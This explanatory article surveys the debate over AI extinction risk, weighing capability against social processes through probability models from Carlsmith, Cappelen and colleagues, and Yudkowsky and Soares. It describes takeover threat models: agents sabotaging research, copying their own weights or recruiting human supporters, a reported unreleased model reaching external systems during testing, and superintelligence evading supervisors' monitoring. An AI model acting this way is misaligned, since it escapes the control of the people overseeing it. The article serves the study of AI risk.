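# Social Processes and Capabilities in the Debate over AI Extinction Risk

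## What the disagreement is about

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI systems, acting on their own or used by people, will cause the death of every living person. Researchers have discussed it for decades, usually in connection with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. The subject drew wide public attention in 2023 and again in September 2026, when a post by a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic received over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

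Much of the debate is about capability, meaning what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone lets it. Some writers think this focus is incomplete, because a catastrophe would also require people to build the system, judge it safe enough, connect it to something important, and miss or ignore the warnings. They would rather focus on social processes, meaning the incentives, habits, rules and decisions by which people and organisations build, test, release and supervise AI. Nearly everyone agrees that both matter, but they disagree about which one determines the outcome and therefore where prevention efforts should go.

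### The 2023 statement and an early objection

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a priority for the whole world, alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leader from Meta signed. The statement does not describe how extinction would come about, or who would have to do what for it to happen.

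Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected that same year. They took "risk from AI" to imply an autonomous rogue agent, and asked about people who use AI negligently, recklessly or maliciously. They argued that any harm a rogue AI might do was far more likely to come from a "rogue human" with AI's help, and to come much sooner. In their view, the greatest risks of past technologies had come from the people who controlled them and used them to gather power and wealth, and the industry leaders among the signatories were in a good position to do the same. They denied that extinction deserved priority over harms already under way, though they did not call it impossible.

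Part of this is now out of date. They supposed that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance that nobody could anticipate. By September 2026, Axios was describing a single year of great leaps in AI's autonomy, cyber capability and ability to speed up AI research. Their other premise, that the future of AI is "fundamentally within our collective control", does not depend on timing in the same way, and the later argument for social processes grew out of it.

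### From training to release

If the future is within human control, we should be able to identify where humans exercise that control. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, all follow roughly the same path, starting with training. Engineers train a very large neural network to predict text and other data, then train it further, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. Executives decide how much money and computing power to give the training run. They also set the safety budget, which is the money, staff, time and computing power that go to safety work.

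Testing usually starts before training ends. Staff and outside evaluators look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for misalignment, which is a system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. Meanwhile, the company's employees use the model in their work, often as an agent, which is a model that runs in a loop with tools so that it can take actions as well as produce text. This internal stage lasts weeks or months, after which the company may release the model to customers. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced cyberattack abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

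Company policies specify who makes the major decisions. Many of these policies rest on capability thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, defines these as levels at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new protections. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds. The company may not deploy a model at the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At "Critical" it must have safeguards in place during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy gave the final decision to the chief executive and an official called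 the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as voluntary, and the policy's changelog lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them from 2026. Rules in California, New York and the European Union now also require developers to plan for the risks of internal use and to report on them. OpenAI addresses its legal obligations in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and continues to define the most serious risks in another framework of its own, where the definitions may differ from those in law. Smaller decisions, such as whether a test machine can connect to the internet, which passwords an agent holds, or whether an alert can wait until morning, rarely reach any of these people or appear in these documents.

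### Why deployment begins before release

In everyday usage, a company deploys a model when it gives customers access. By that definition, most of the path above involves no deployment, which is a serious defect if harm can start before customers have access. Apollo Research (2025), a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, defines "internal deployment" as making a system available for access or use exclusively by the organisation that developed it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) explains that agents at work inside a company could try to sabotage AI research, copy their own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outside hardware, or win over human supporters. Tests that only control public release do not prevent misbehaviour during training or internal use. Societies already demand strong security from researchers who handle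 dangerous pathogens, long before any deployment.

This was a forecast when METR wrote it in January 2025. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test systems, paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run and began rewriting its framework. Nine months earlier, in a company survey for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025), OpenAI had said that it had no model at the Critical level and expected to update the framework before it reached one.

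A dangerous deployment must therefore mean using a system anywhere it can cause serious harm, including internally and in any test that can reach real systems. Lawyers face the same problem of definition. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the European duty to report has limits, and that regulators must interpret it in light of its purpose to keep incidents like OpenAI's from going unreported.

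*Beware delaying public deployment* makes a more radical version of the point. It discusses AI 2027, a fictional but detailed forecast in which a misaligned superintelligence has the trust of company and government leaders by December 2027, but humanity is not killed until 2030. In that scenario, anyone who waits for a public release before intervening has waited too long. The essay also argues that releasing later is not necessarily more cautious, because a large gap between what a company runs internally and what the public can use makes it harder for society to understand the technology and react to it.

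### Two positions on capability

In April 2025, Narayanan, one of the 2023 objectors, and the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor compared the two positions in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe two causal steps: growing capability gives AI systems power, meaning the ability to modify the environment, and power leads to loss of control. They accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely, so prevention has to block one of the two steps. In their account, people who fear superintelligence have given up on keeping power from very capable systems and rely on alignment, the attempt to make even a powerful system act in accordance with human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that alignment will work and want to withhold the power. The methods they propose are mostly familiar from engineering: audits, monitoring, minimal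 access rights, automatic cut-offs and actions that people can reverse.

Those who put capability first also think human choices matter, but mainly the choices people make before a very capable system exists. In their view, later choices stop working beyond some level of capability, because a system that plans better than its supervisors can get around their monitoring. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects a permanent loss of control if anyone builds superintelligence without more robust alignment, and says most people could then die, according to Axios. An essay in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) concludes that only an international ban on more powerful systems would bring the risk down to an acceptable level. Such a ban would be a very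 demanding choice, and people would have to make it before those systems were built.

Those who hold the rival position treat capability as necessary for the harm, but also look for the chain of human decisions it required. If any one of those decisions had gone differently, the harm would not have occurred, or at least not by that route.

A line of probability shows where the two part company. Let K be the event that someone builds a system capable of causing human extinction, and let E be extinction by that system. Since E cannot happen without K,

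P(E) = P(K) × P(E | K).

Both sides can accept this. The capability-first writer believes that P(E | K) is high for any conduct we can realistically expect from companies and governments, and therefore works on P(K). The other side believes that P(E | K) varies a great deal with that conduct. For Narayanan and Kapoor, this belief depends on another, that AI is not in any useful sense more intelligent than people acting with AI's help. If that is wrong, supervisors with good tools can no longer keep up with the AI they supervise, and the case that P(E | K) is easy to lower becomes much weaker.

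Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a failure-mode analysis from October, offer a vocabulary that either side could use. A sociotechnical system, in their definition, has five kinds of component: AI systems, humans, institutions, infrastructure and incentives. They are careful to add that the list leaves open how the components are related, and that anyone assessing a risk must supply the connections. They then sketch four pathways to catastrophe, through autonomous misalignment, human misuse, organisational failure and competitive pressure, and write each as a function of several factors. Organisational failure, for instance, is

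ρ_org = f_org(C, X, O, W),

where C is capability, X the system's access to the outside world, O the vulnerability of the organisation and W the weakness of safeguards. C, X and W appear in all four functions. Autonomy and strategic competence appear only in the one for misalignment. The two authors decline to multiply the factors together, since a single zero would then cancel the whole risk, and some harms can do without one factor or another: a single action may have lasting effects even if the system never runs again.

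This scheme helps keep track of the factors involved, but it does not settle the dispute. Sienicki and Sienicki do not specify the form of the functions or their weights, so the scheme is compatible with a world in which capability, once high enough, outweighs every other factor. It does require both sides to use "extinction" strictly, to mean that no humans remain. A disaster that killed billions would not qualify, so explaining how a company came to have a grave accident is not enough to explain how everyone would die.

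### Three claims that need different evidence

People who stress social processes often treat three claims as one: that social processes cause part of the risk, that they are easier to change than capabilities, and that they get too little attention in the debate. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

Establishing causation requires studying cases in which something went wrong and working out why. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) examines real incidents by their "sociotechnical failure modes", the ways in which a system, its makers and users, or the society around it bring about harm. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) gathers organisational errors that recur across technological disasters, with examples in which research has found each error to be a contributing factor or precondition. One such error is normalization of deviance, the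 sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the gradual acceptance of a known departure from safety norms because no disaster has followed yet. This is good evidence about accidents, but there are no past cases of human extinction to study, and a collection of disasters cannot show how many organisations made the same mistakes without a disaster following. *Unsafe at any AUC* also holds that designing a hazard out of a system is better than controlling it afterwards, which is close to what advocates of a ban want.

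Judging whether social processes are easier to change than capabilities requires comparing attempts to change each. Narayanan and Kapoor have a respectable record of attempts to change social processes. They describe races to the bottom on safety among American clothing factories, meatpackers, steamboat operators, mines and airlines, and say each race ended once regulation made companies bear the costs. They see the same pattern in self-driving cars, where Waymo leads the market with a reputation for a strong safety culture (how an organisation's members treat warnings, doubts and risk in daily practice), while its more aggressive competitor Cruise lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. But their essay leaves out military AI, and they worry less about races to develop AI methods than about races to deploy applications, whereas the dangers of internal use arise largely in development.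 Their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, recommends making society more resilient rather than restricting releases, but acknowledges that governments have so far been reluctant to pay for this and discusses why. A rule that is easy to change is also not necessarily easy to improve, since a company that can rewrite its safety policy five times in a year can also loosen it. There is even less evidence about how easily capabilities can be limited. OpenAI's pause in August 2026 shows that a developer can stop a training run, but is little evidence that it could stay stopped while its competitors carried on.

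Showing that writers neglect social processes requires counting what they write about. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) reports a review she conducted with Balint Gyevnar of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction, and about two thirds proposed or tested practical remedies. This is evidence against the idea that researchers have been obsessed with doomsday. But most of the papers concerned engineering problems and cybersecurity, so the review does not show that researchers were studying company incentives. Kasirzadeh also thinks that hearings, opinion pages and entrepreneurs have let the extinction scenario dominate. Those who warned of extinction did not ignore incentives, since the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9*, which announced the one-sentence statement, also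 carried an item on competitive pressures. The claim that writers ignore social processes therefore looks false. It is more plausible that they name these processes but seldom trace how they work. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* supports this weaker claim by observing that most classifications of AI harm do not address how the harms arise.

One can do that tracing in particular cases by asking the same questions of each. Which choices mattered, and who could have made them differently? What did the system's capability contribute, and would a weaker model in the same hands have done the same damage? What would have happened if the choices or the capability had been different, given that another company might have made the same choices a few months later?

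## Two estimates of extinction risk built step by step

The formula P(E) = P(K) × P(E | K) combines everything that companies and governments might do about a dangerous system, once it exists, into one term, P(E | K). Two works divide the path to catastrophe into smaller events and give a probability for each, which makes it easier to see how much of the total risk depends on what people do.

Both estimates cover more than extinction. Joseph Carlsmith estimates the risk of "existential catastrophe", an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne count near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as well as extinction. The chance of extinction by the routes they describe must therefore be smaller than their totals.

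### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, asked how likely it is that humanity will permanently lose power to AI systems by 2070. He wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and later announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models. His argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how gaining power over people would help them carry out those plans. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true.

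| Premise | Probability | Running product | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% | Capability |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | Incentives |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% | Alignment and deployment |
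| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | Deployment |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | Correction |
| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | Value judgement |

The last column simplifies a good deal. Most of Carlsmith's doubt about premise 2, which looks social, is technical. He thought planning and strategic awareness might prove less useful than they seem, in which case collections of narrow systems could do most tasks. Premise 3 looks more technical but includes the judgement of whoever decides to deploy. Carlsmith expected regulation, liability and fear of personal harm to make a doubtful system less attractive to deploy, and competition and uneven levels of caution to make it more attractive.

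Human conduct matters most in premises 4 and 5. Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come before any damage on the scale of a trillion dollars, so premise 4 requires people to have responded badly to those warnings. He still gave it 65 percent, because many organisations would be able to run such systems, the less responsible ones would go ahead, and the others would feel pressure to follow. Premise 5 requires people to fail again after the damage, when they could recall products, pass laws, sign international agreements or, if frightened enough, ban whole classes of system. Carlsmith's precedents include the retreat from nuclear power after accidents and the general avoidance of human cloning. But he noted that rapid gains in capability would leave less time for any of this, so premise 5 also depends partly on what the systems can do.

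If companies and governments respond to early failures well enough to halve the probability of premise 4, from 65 to 32.5 percent, the total falls from 5.1 to about 2.6 percent. Halving the probability of premise 1 would have the same effect, because the total is the product of the premises' probabilities. The arithmetic is therefore no reason to prefer work on social processes to work on capability. That choice depends on which probability people can actually halve, and on whether the others stay the same.

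A company that gets better at catching clumsy failures may be left with failures by systems skilled enough to escape notice, which are harder to correct. If this raised premise 5 from 40 to 60 percent, the total would be about 3.9 percent, and half of the improvement would be lost.

Carlsmith was unsure of his numbers. His low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. He also regarded 5 percent as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, and in May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. His estimate for premise 1, 65 percent by 2070, is now the most outdated. It looks too low after the leaps in autonomy and cyber capability that Axios described in September 2026. Raising it to 100 percent and leaving the others unchanged gives a total of 7.9 percent. Nearly all of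 the remaining doubt then comes from the premises about incentives, alignment, deployment and correction.

### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, begins with the ways humanity could survive. It states the argument for doom as two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes two ways each could be false.

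- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it powerful enough.
- Alignment: extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: extremely powerful systems with dangerous goals exist, but people reliably detect and disable them.

Any one of these is enough, so destruction requires all four to fail:

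P(destruction) = f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄.

Here f₁ is the chance that there is no technical plateau. Each later f is the chance that the next layer of protection fails, given that all earlier layers have failed.

If every layer has an even chance of working, the risk is 0.5⁴, or 6.25 percent. Cappelen and his co-authors also imagine someone who hopes mainly for a ban, and who gives a technical plateau a 5 percent chance of success, a ban 30 percent, alignment 20 percent and oversight 10 percent. The risk is then 0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.90, or 47.9 percent. If a ban were certain to fail (f₂ = 1), the two totals would rise to 12.5 and 68.4 percent. The possibility of a ban therefore cuts the risk by half in the first calculation and by three tenths in the second.

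Such a decision would have to last, since Cappelen and colleagues are asking about survival over a few thousand years. They see three obstacles: people don't generally agree that AI threatens humanity's existence, the rewards for building it are large, and any developer that stops would leave its rivals still building it. They think an accident could overcome the lack of agreement and the problem of rivals if it was large, an AI system had clearly caused it, and nobody could easily blame human error or promise to fix the fault. The historical evidence is mixed. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, but cars kill more than a million people a year and nobody has banned them. These examples don't come close to showing that a ban could last a thousand years.

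The two calculations have the same logical form, because the failure of each safety layer is a step that disaster needs, and any of Carlsmith's premises, if false, is a way to survive. They differ in how omissions affect the result. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of the steps that disaster needs, so his estimate is too low if disaster could also happen without one of them. Cappelen and his co-authors multiply the probabilities that each route to safety fails, so any route they missed would make their estimate too high.

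The starting point also changes what a sceptic has to defend. A sceptic can answer Carlsmith's list by picking the weakest premise and calling the whole story speculative, but answering the list of survival stories requires saying which of them will work, and how confidently. Cappelen and colleagues use this to argue that a risk of at least 5 percent is hard to avoid. Someone who thinks a plateau of either kind has an 80 percent chance of saving humanity still needs 75 percent confidence in alignment and oversight together to bring the total risk down to 5 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate covers thousands of years, so its agreement with Carlsmith's 5 percent by 2070 is a coincidence.

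### Does splitting an event make it look unlikely?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that AI will probably destroy humanity, objects to building estimates step by step. His example, in *Multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast that the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave him at best an even chance at each, and arrived at about 2 percent. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Even chances at the other two would have implied a 25 percent chance of winning the nomination, but his chance on prediction markets was 75 percent.

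Yudkowsky attributes such results to three errors. Forecasters fail to imagine how much they would have learned if the early stages had happened. They overlook ways to reach the final outcome without passing through every stage. They are also reluctant to assign probabilities near 0 or 1, so listing enough stages can make almost any event look unlikely.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, applied the objection to Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). He pointed out that someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.5 percent for six steps and 12.5 percent for three, and Carlsmith's 5 percent falls between them. Soares's own estimates also illustrate the problem. He reached 77 percent with a three-step version of the argument but only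 69 percent with the six steps, for which he chose the numbers quickly. He took the gap as a sign that he too had failed to make his later probabilities extreme enough.

Carlsmith replied that some claims do require many things to happen. His example was a prediction that you will win the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. A forecaster should break that prediction into parts. In *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI* he added that refusing to do so can hide how much a claim requires. He had also tried the argument with three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. The match is weaker support than it seems, because he had deliberately kept the two sets of figures consistent, and he said the exercise did little to remove the bias.

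The objection applies equally to the survival stories. A reader with no strong opinions, who gives every layer an even chance, gets a 6.25 percent chance of doom because the list has four entries. Soares proposed a different check, multiplying the probabilities of the things that survival requires. Suppose that humanity must have at least 20 years to prepare (50 percent likely), an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy (75 percent), and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and is competent at it (60 percent). The chance of survival is then 22.5 percent. Those were not his own numbers, but the same mild uncertainty can make either doom or survival look unlikely, depending on which list is used. He developed this picture a year later, posting as So8res (2022), in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)*, where most of the possible outcomes end in ruin and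 only a few are safe.

Carlsmith answers that survival does not require all three. A mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, and humanity might get through with less than 20 years. That seems right, and it considerably weakens the case for the 22.5 percent figure. But the same kind of doubt applies to the premises on his own list, so the 5 percent figure also remains in question. The dispute is about whether the later probabilities in each list properly account for the earlier ones.

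### One cause behind several steps

One cause can often weaken several protections together. The race between developers is the clearest case in the survival stories. It makes a ban difficult because any developer that keeps going may collect the rewards. It undermines alignment because a company that built a system with no interest in humans would keep working until it had one it could exploit. It also weakens oversight because researchers will keep building more powerful systems as long as the existing ones seem safe. In Carlsmith's argument, a poor safety culture could similarly weaken several protections by leading a company to deploy a doubtful system, discount the first failures and act too late on the serious ones.

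A small example with invented numbers gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let technical plateau fail half the time whatever people do. For the other three layers, let the world be either cautious or racing, with equal probability. In a cautious world each of those layers fails 20 percent of the time, and in a racing world each fails 80 percent of the time. Every layer still fails half the time on average, and anyone who multiplies the averages will get 6.25 percent again. The correct figure is

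0.5 × (0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.8³) = 0.13.

That is 13 percent, about twice as much. The failure of a ban is evidence that the world is a racing one, so alignment then fails 68 percent of the time. If both have failed, oversight fails about 76 percent of the time. Multiplying conditional probabilities is still valid, but people rarely raise the later ones by that much. If the chance of a racing world falls from one half to one quarter, the total drops to 6.7 percent, even with no improvement in techniques for alignment or monitoring. If the shared cause is social, this is a strong argument for working on that cause.

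Shared causes can also build up slowly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes an "accumulative" path in which AI gradually erodes economic and political structures until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. Institutions weakened this way would be bad at agreeing on a ban and enforcing oversight.

Sometimes success at one layer weakens another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a system that could destroy a small city in 2030, and a safety technique that stops it. Because the city survives, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the technique and destroys humanity. They conclude only that work on preventing accidents may have a hidden downside, and that its advocates should use near misses to argue for a ban. They don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) similarly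 argues that restricting access to powerful models and to research may help against some dangers, while the danger that a few people will concentrate power calls for wider access and more openness.

The shared cause may not be social. When Soares pressed him on this, Carlsmith suggested three candidates: a very fast rise in capability, general incompetence in society, and Yudkowsky being right about most things. Carlsmith doubted that the difficulty of alignment itself has much to do with how well society responds. The arithmetic looks the same whichever candidate is correct, but the remedies differ.

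Soares and Carlsmith disagreed most concretely about warnings. Soares called the coronavirus a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments would not even ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to the strong reactions that followed much smaller nuclear accidents. He expected research bans and intense international coordination if an AI system killed 50 million people before anyone could stop it. Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but thought it unlikely, because few systems could do that much damage without also being able to kill everyone. Carlsmith was already considering raising his probability for premise 5 for a similar reason. Doubling it to 80 percent would by itself bring his total just above 10 percent, although the May 2022 note doesn't attribute his revision to any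 one premise. If Soares is right, premises 4 and 5 describe nearly a single event, with hardly any time for correction between them, and the choices that matter are the ones people make before they build the system.

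## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: the case for putting capability first

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for a general audience that makes the case for stopping before anyone builds a superintelligence. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky is co-founder and Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long worked on the alignment problem.

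In a passage that Lawfare quotes in its review, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like today's understanding of AI. The claim is conditional and sets no date. In terms of P(E) = P(K) × P(E | K), they put P(E | K) close to 1 no matter who builds the superintelligence.

### The argument, premise by premise

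The book's argument has roughly six premises.

1. Intelligence is the source of humanity's power over the world, and machines can have more of it than people do.
2. Developers grow AI systems and do not design them, so nobody understands in detail what a system has learned.
3. Training a system to succeed at long and difficult tasks also trains it to pursue goals persistently.
4. The goals it acquires will differ from the ones its developers had in mind.
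5. A superintelligence with such goals would have uses for the matter and energy that people need to live, and would win any conflict with them.
6. Developers must get this right on the first attempt, because they cannot correct a superintelligence that has already got out of their control.

Lawfare's review gives two reasons for the first premise. No law of physics keeps silicon minds below biological ones, and people once thought aeroplanes and nuclear weapons were impossible too. The second premise describes how engineers make a large language model. They arrange billions of numbers, and training adjusts them until the output scores well. Engineers can read every number, but they can't tell from this what the model wants, or whether "wants" is the right word.

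The book draws on evolution to support its fourth premise. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, which left people with a taste for sweetness, and they went on to invent sweeteners with no energy in them. The taste matched its purpose only in the environment that shaped it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same kind of mismatch in a trained system once it has options it never had in training. The analogy is a good reason to expect some mismatch but a weaker reason to expect a fatal one, so the case for a fatal mismatch also depends on the fifth premise.

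Changing Lanes' *Book Review* explains the fifth premise with the example of playing chess against Magnus Carlsen: you can predict that you will lose, even though you can't predict his moves. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the book's definition of intelligence already assumes its conclusion. The objection has some force, because if "superintelligent" means "able to beat us at anything", the premise is true by definition, and the open question is whether anyone can build such a thing. The chess comparison is also incomplete, because chess players start with the same pieces, while an AI system starts with whatever access people have given it and would have to gain the rest by persuasion, theft or invention. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would do this easily.

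None of the premises refers to a company, a budget or a regulator. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, a page on the book's companion site, that they don't think any team could build a superintelligence with modern methods without causing a catastrophe.

Some invented numbers show why company culture matters so little if alignment is this hard. Suppose a careless team would fail 99.9 percent of the time and a careful one 99 percent. Care then makes survival ten times as likely, but failure is still almost certain. If the careless team would instead fail 90 percent of the time and the careful one only 20 percent, culture would decide the outcome in most cases. People who agree about how badly AI companies behave can therefore still disagree about whether better behaviour would save anyone, because they disagree about how hard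 alignment is.

### How the book's authors explain the race

Yudkowsky and Soares still write a good deal about company culture. Asked whether the most reckless companies will also be the least competent, they answer that cutting corners often helps a company compete. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after managers had played down a flaw in the flight control system. Both companies are still very large. Narayanan and Kapoor's history of self-driving cars offers a counterexample in Cruise, which cut corners and lost its licence. The difference seems to be whether a regulator can take away a company's right to operate, which supports regulation more than it supports a general claim about recklessness.

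*Making Sense of the Death Race*, another page from *If Anyone Builds It*, asks why people would build something that could kill them. One common answer is that each engineer expects someone else to build it anyway and would rather be rich in the meantime. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is partly right but overstates the role of game theory. They put more weight on ordinary optimism and a habit of treating extreme risks as normal. Bridge engineers, they write, generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophe for human civilisation at between 10 and 25 percent, at least ten thousand times the bridge engineers' limit. Yudkowsky and Soares also suspect that many people in the field accept the danger in the abstract without really feeling it.

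This resembles Vaughan's normalization of deviance, though the AI field never had a norm like the bridge engineers' to depart from. One of the book's historical cases also connects culture to the sixth premise. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded, and his apprentice went on to develop better precautions. Engineering cultures have usually improved in this way, which requires that some people survive an accident and learn from it.

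Culture therefore has two roles in their account. It explains why companies are racing, and it is a second route to disaster. Even if today's technology made a safe superintelligence remotely possible, they add, a company with today's level of seriousness would almost inevitably fumble it. A reader who rejects their view of alignment can't use this second argument to dismiss culture, because it implies that culture would be fatal by itself.

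### Strong claims about AI and weak claims about people

Critics have suspected that the case is really about society. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds work on AI safety, said the institute's argument seemed to him almost more sociology than computer science, because it assumes that people won't react until too late, won't give up rewards and won't coordinate. He thought this was why people found it overconfident, since sociology is not known for accurate predictions.

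Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, replied in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with the kind of broad ability that lets human brains do astrophysics. Bensinger's earlier list, *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, gave ten reasons, and another critic, Stefan Schubert, had counted nine about the nature of AI and one about society's response. Bensinger answered that the proportions were about right. He said the argument needs strong claims that making AGI safe is very hard, and that keeping everyone else from using a dangerous system is also hard and calls for unusual measures. It needs only weak claims about society, such as that if fifty random large AI companies could use dangerous AGI, at least one of them would.

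His other weak claim is that humanity doesn't reliably scale its efforts to the size of a problem, however strange the problem is. He grants that people might well panic and ban things. He thinks this could delay superintelligence by five years or, with great luck, twenty. But he would still expect a catastrophe if superintelligence came in 2055 instead of 2035, because the technical problem would remain.

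Schubert objected that whether AI brings doom depends on society's response, which is uncertain, so doom must be uncertain too. Bensinger agreed that there was a tension and called uncertainty about society one of his largest sources of hope. But he pointed out that a person can be unsure how a civilisation will behave and still be fairly confident that it won't do one particular, very demanding thing. An adequate response requires many things to go right together, and a person doesn't need special knowledge of politics to expect that they won't.

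That is a fair answer to the charge of overconfidence, but it doesn't show that society is a minor cause. A claim can be weak, meaning that nearly everyone would accept it, and the outcome can still depend completely on its being true. For example, it is a very weak claim that someone in a large city will be careless with a cigarette this summer, yet many fires depend on such carelessness. If Bensinger is right about the technology, ordinary human conduct is enough for disaster and only extraordinary conduct would prevent it. He also conceded that the two kinds of claim overlap. How hard alignment is depends partly on what people need the system to do, and if strangers would destroy the world with a dangerous AI, a safe one has to stop them, which is very hard.

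### At least one of many

The example of fifty companies has a simple formula behind it. If each developer makes a fatal choice with probability p, it avoids one with probability 1 − p. If n developers choose independently, all of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one fatal choice) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Developers | p = 1% | p = 2.5% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 7% | 14% |
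| 10 | 10% | 22% | 40% |
| 50 | 39% | 72% | 92% |

With three developers, halving p from 5 to 2.5 percent roughly halves the total risk. With fifty, the same improvement lowers it only from 92 to 72 percent. To keep the total at 5 percent, each of three developers could run a risk of about 1.7 percent, while each of fifty would have to stay near 0.1 percent. This is the best argument for the view that safety culture stops mattering once many organisations have the capability. An excellent average culture won't help, because the outcome depends on the worst decision.

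The assumption most likely to be wrong is that developers' risks are independent. Developers hire from the same pool of people, copy one another's methods and watch one another's release dates, and a race pushes all of them to hurry. Suppose there is a one in four chance that developers race, which gives each a 17 percent risk, and a three in four chance that they are cautious, which gives each a 1 percent risk. Each developer's average risk is still 5 percent. Compared with independence, the total risk falls from 92 to about 55 percent for fifty developers, but only from 14 to 13 percent for three. If all developers decided exactly alike, the total risk would be 5 percent however many there were.

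A shared cause raised the risk when disaster required every layer of protection to fail. Here it lowers the risk, because one bad decision is enough for disaster and a shared cause concentrates bad decisions in fewer possible worlds. A shared cause also gives the general culture more influence. In the example, an industry of fifty developers is almost certain to make a fatal choice in a racing world and has a 39 percent chance of making one in a cautious world. That is a large difference for a social process to make, but a 39 percent chance is still dangerous.

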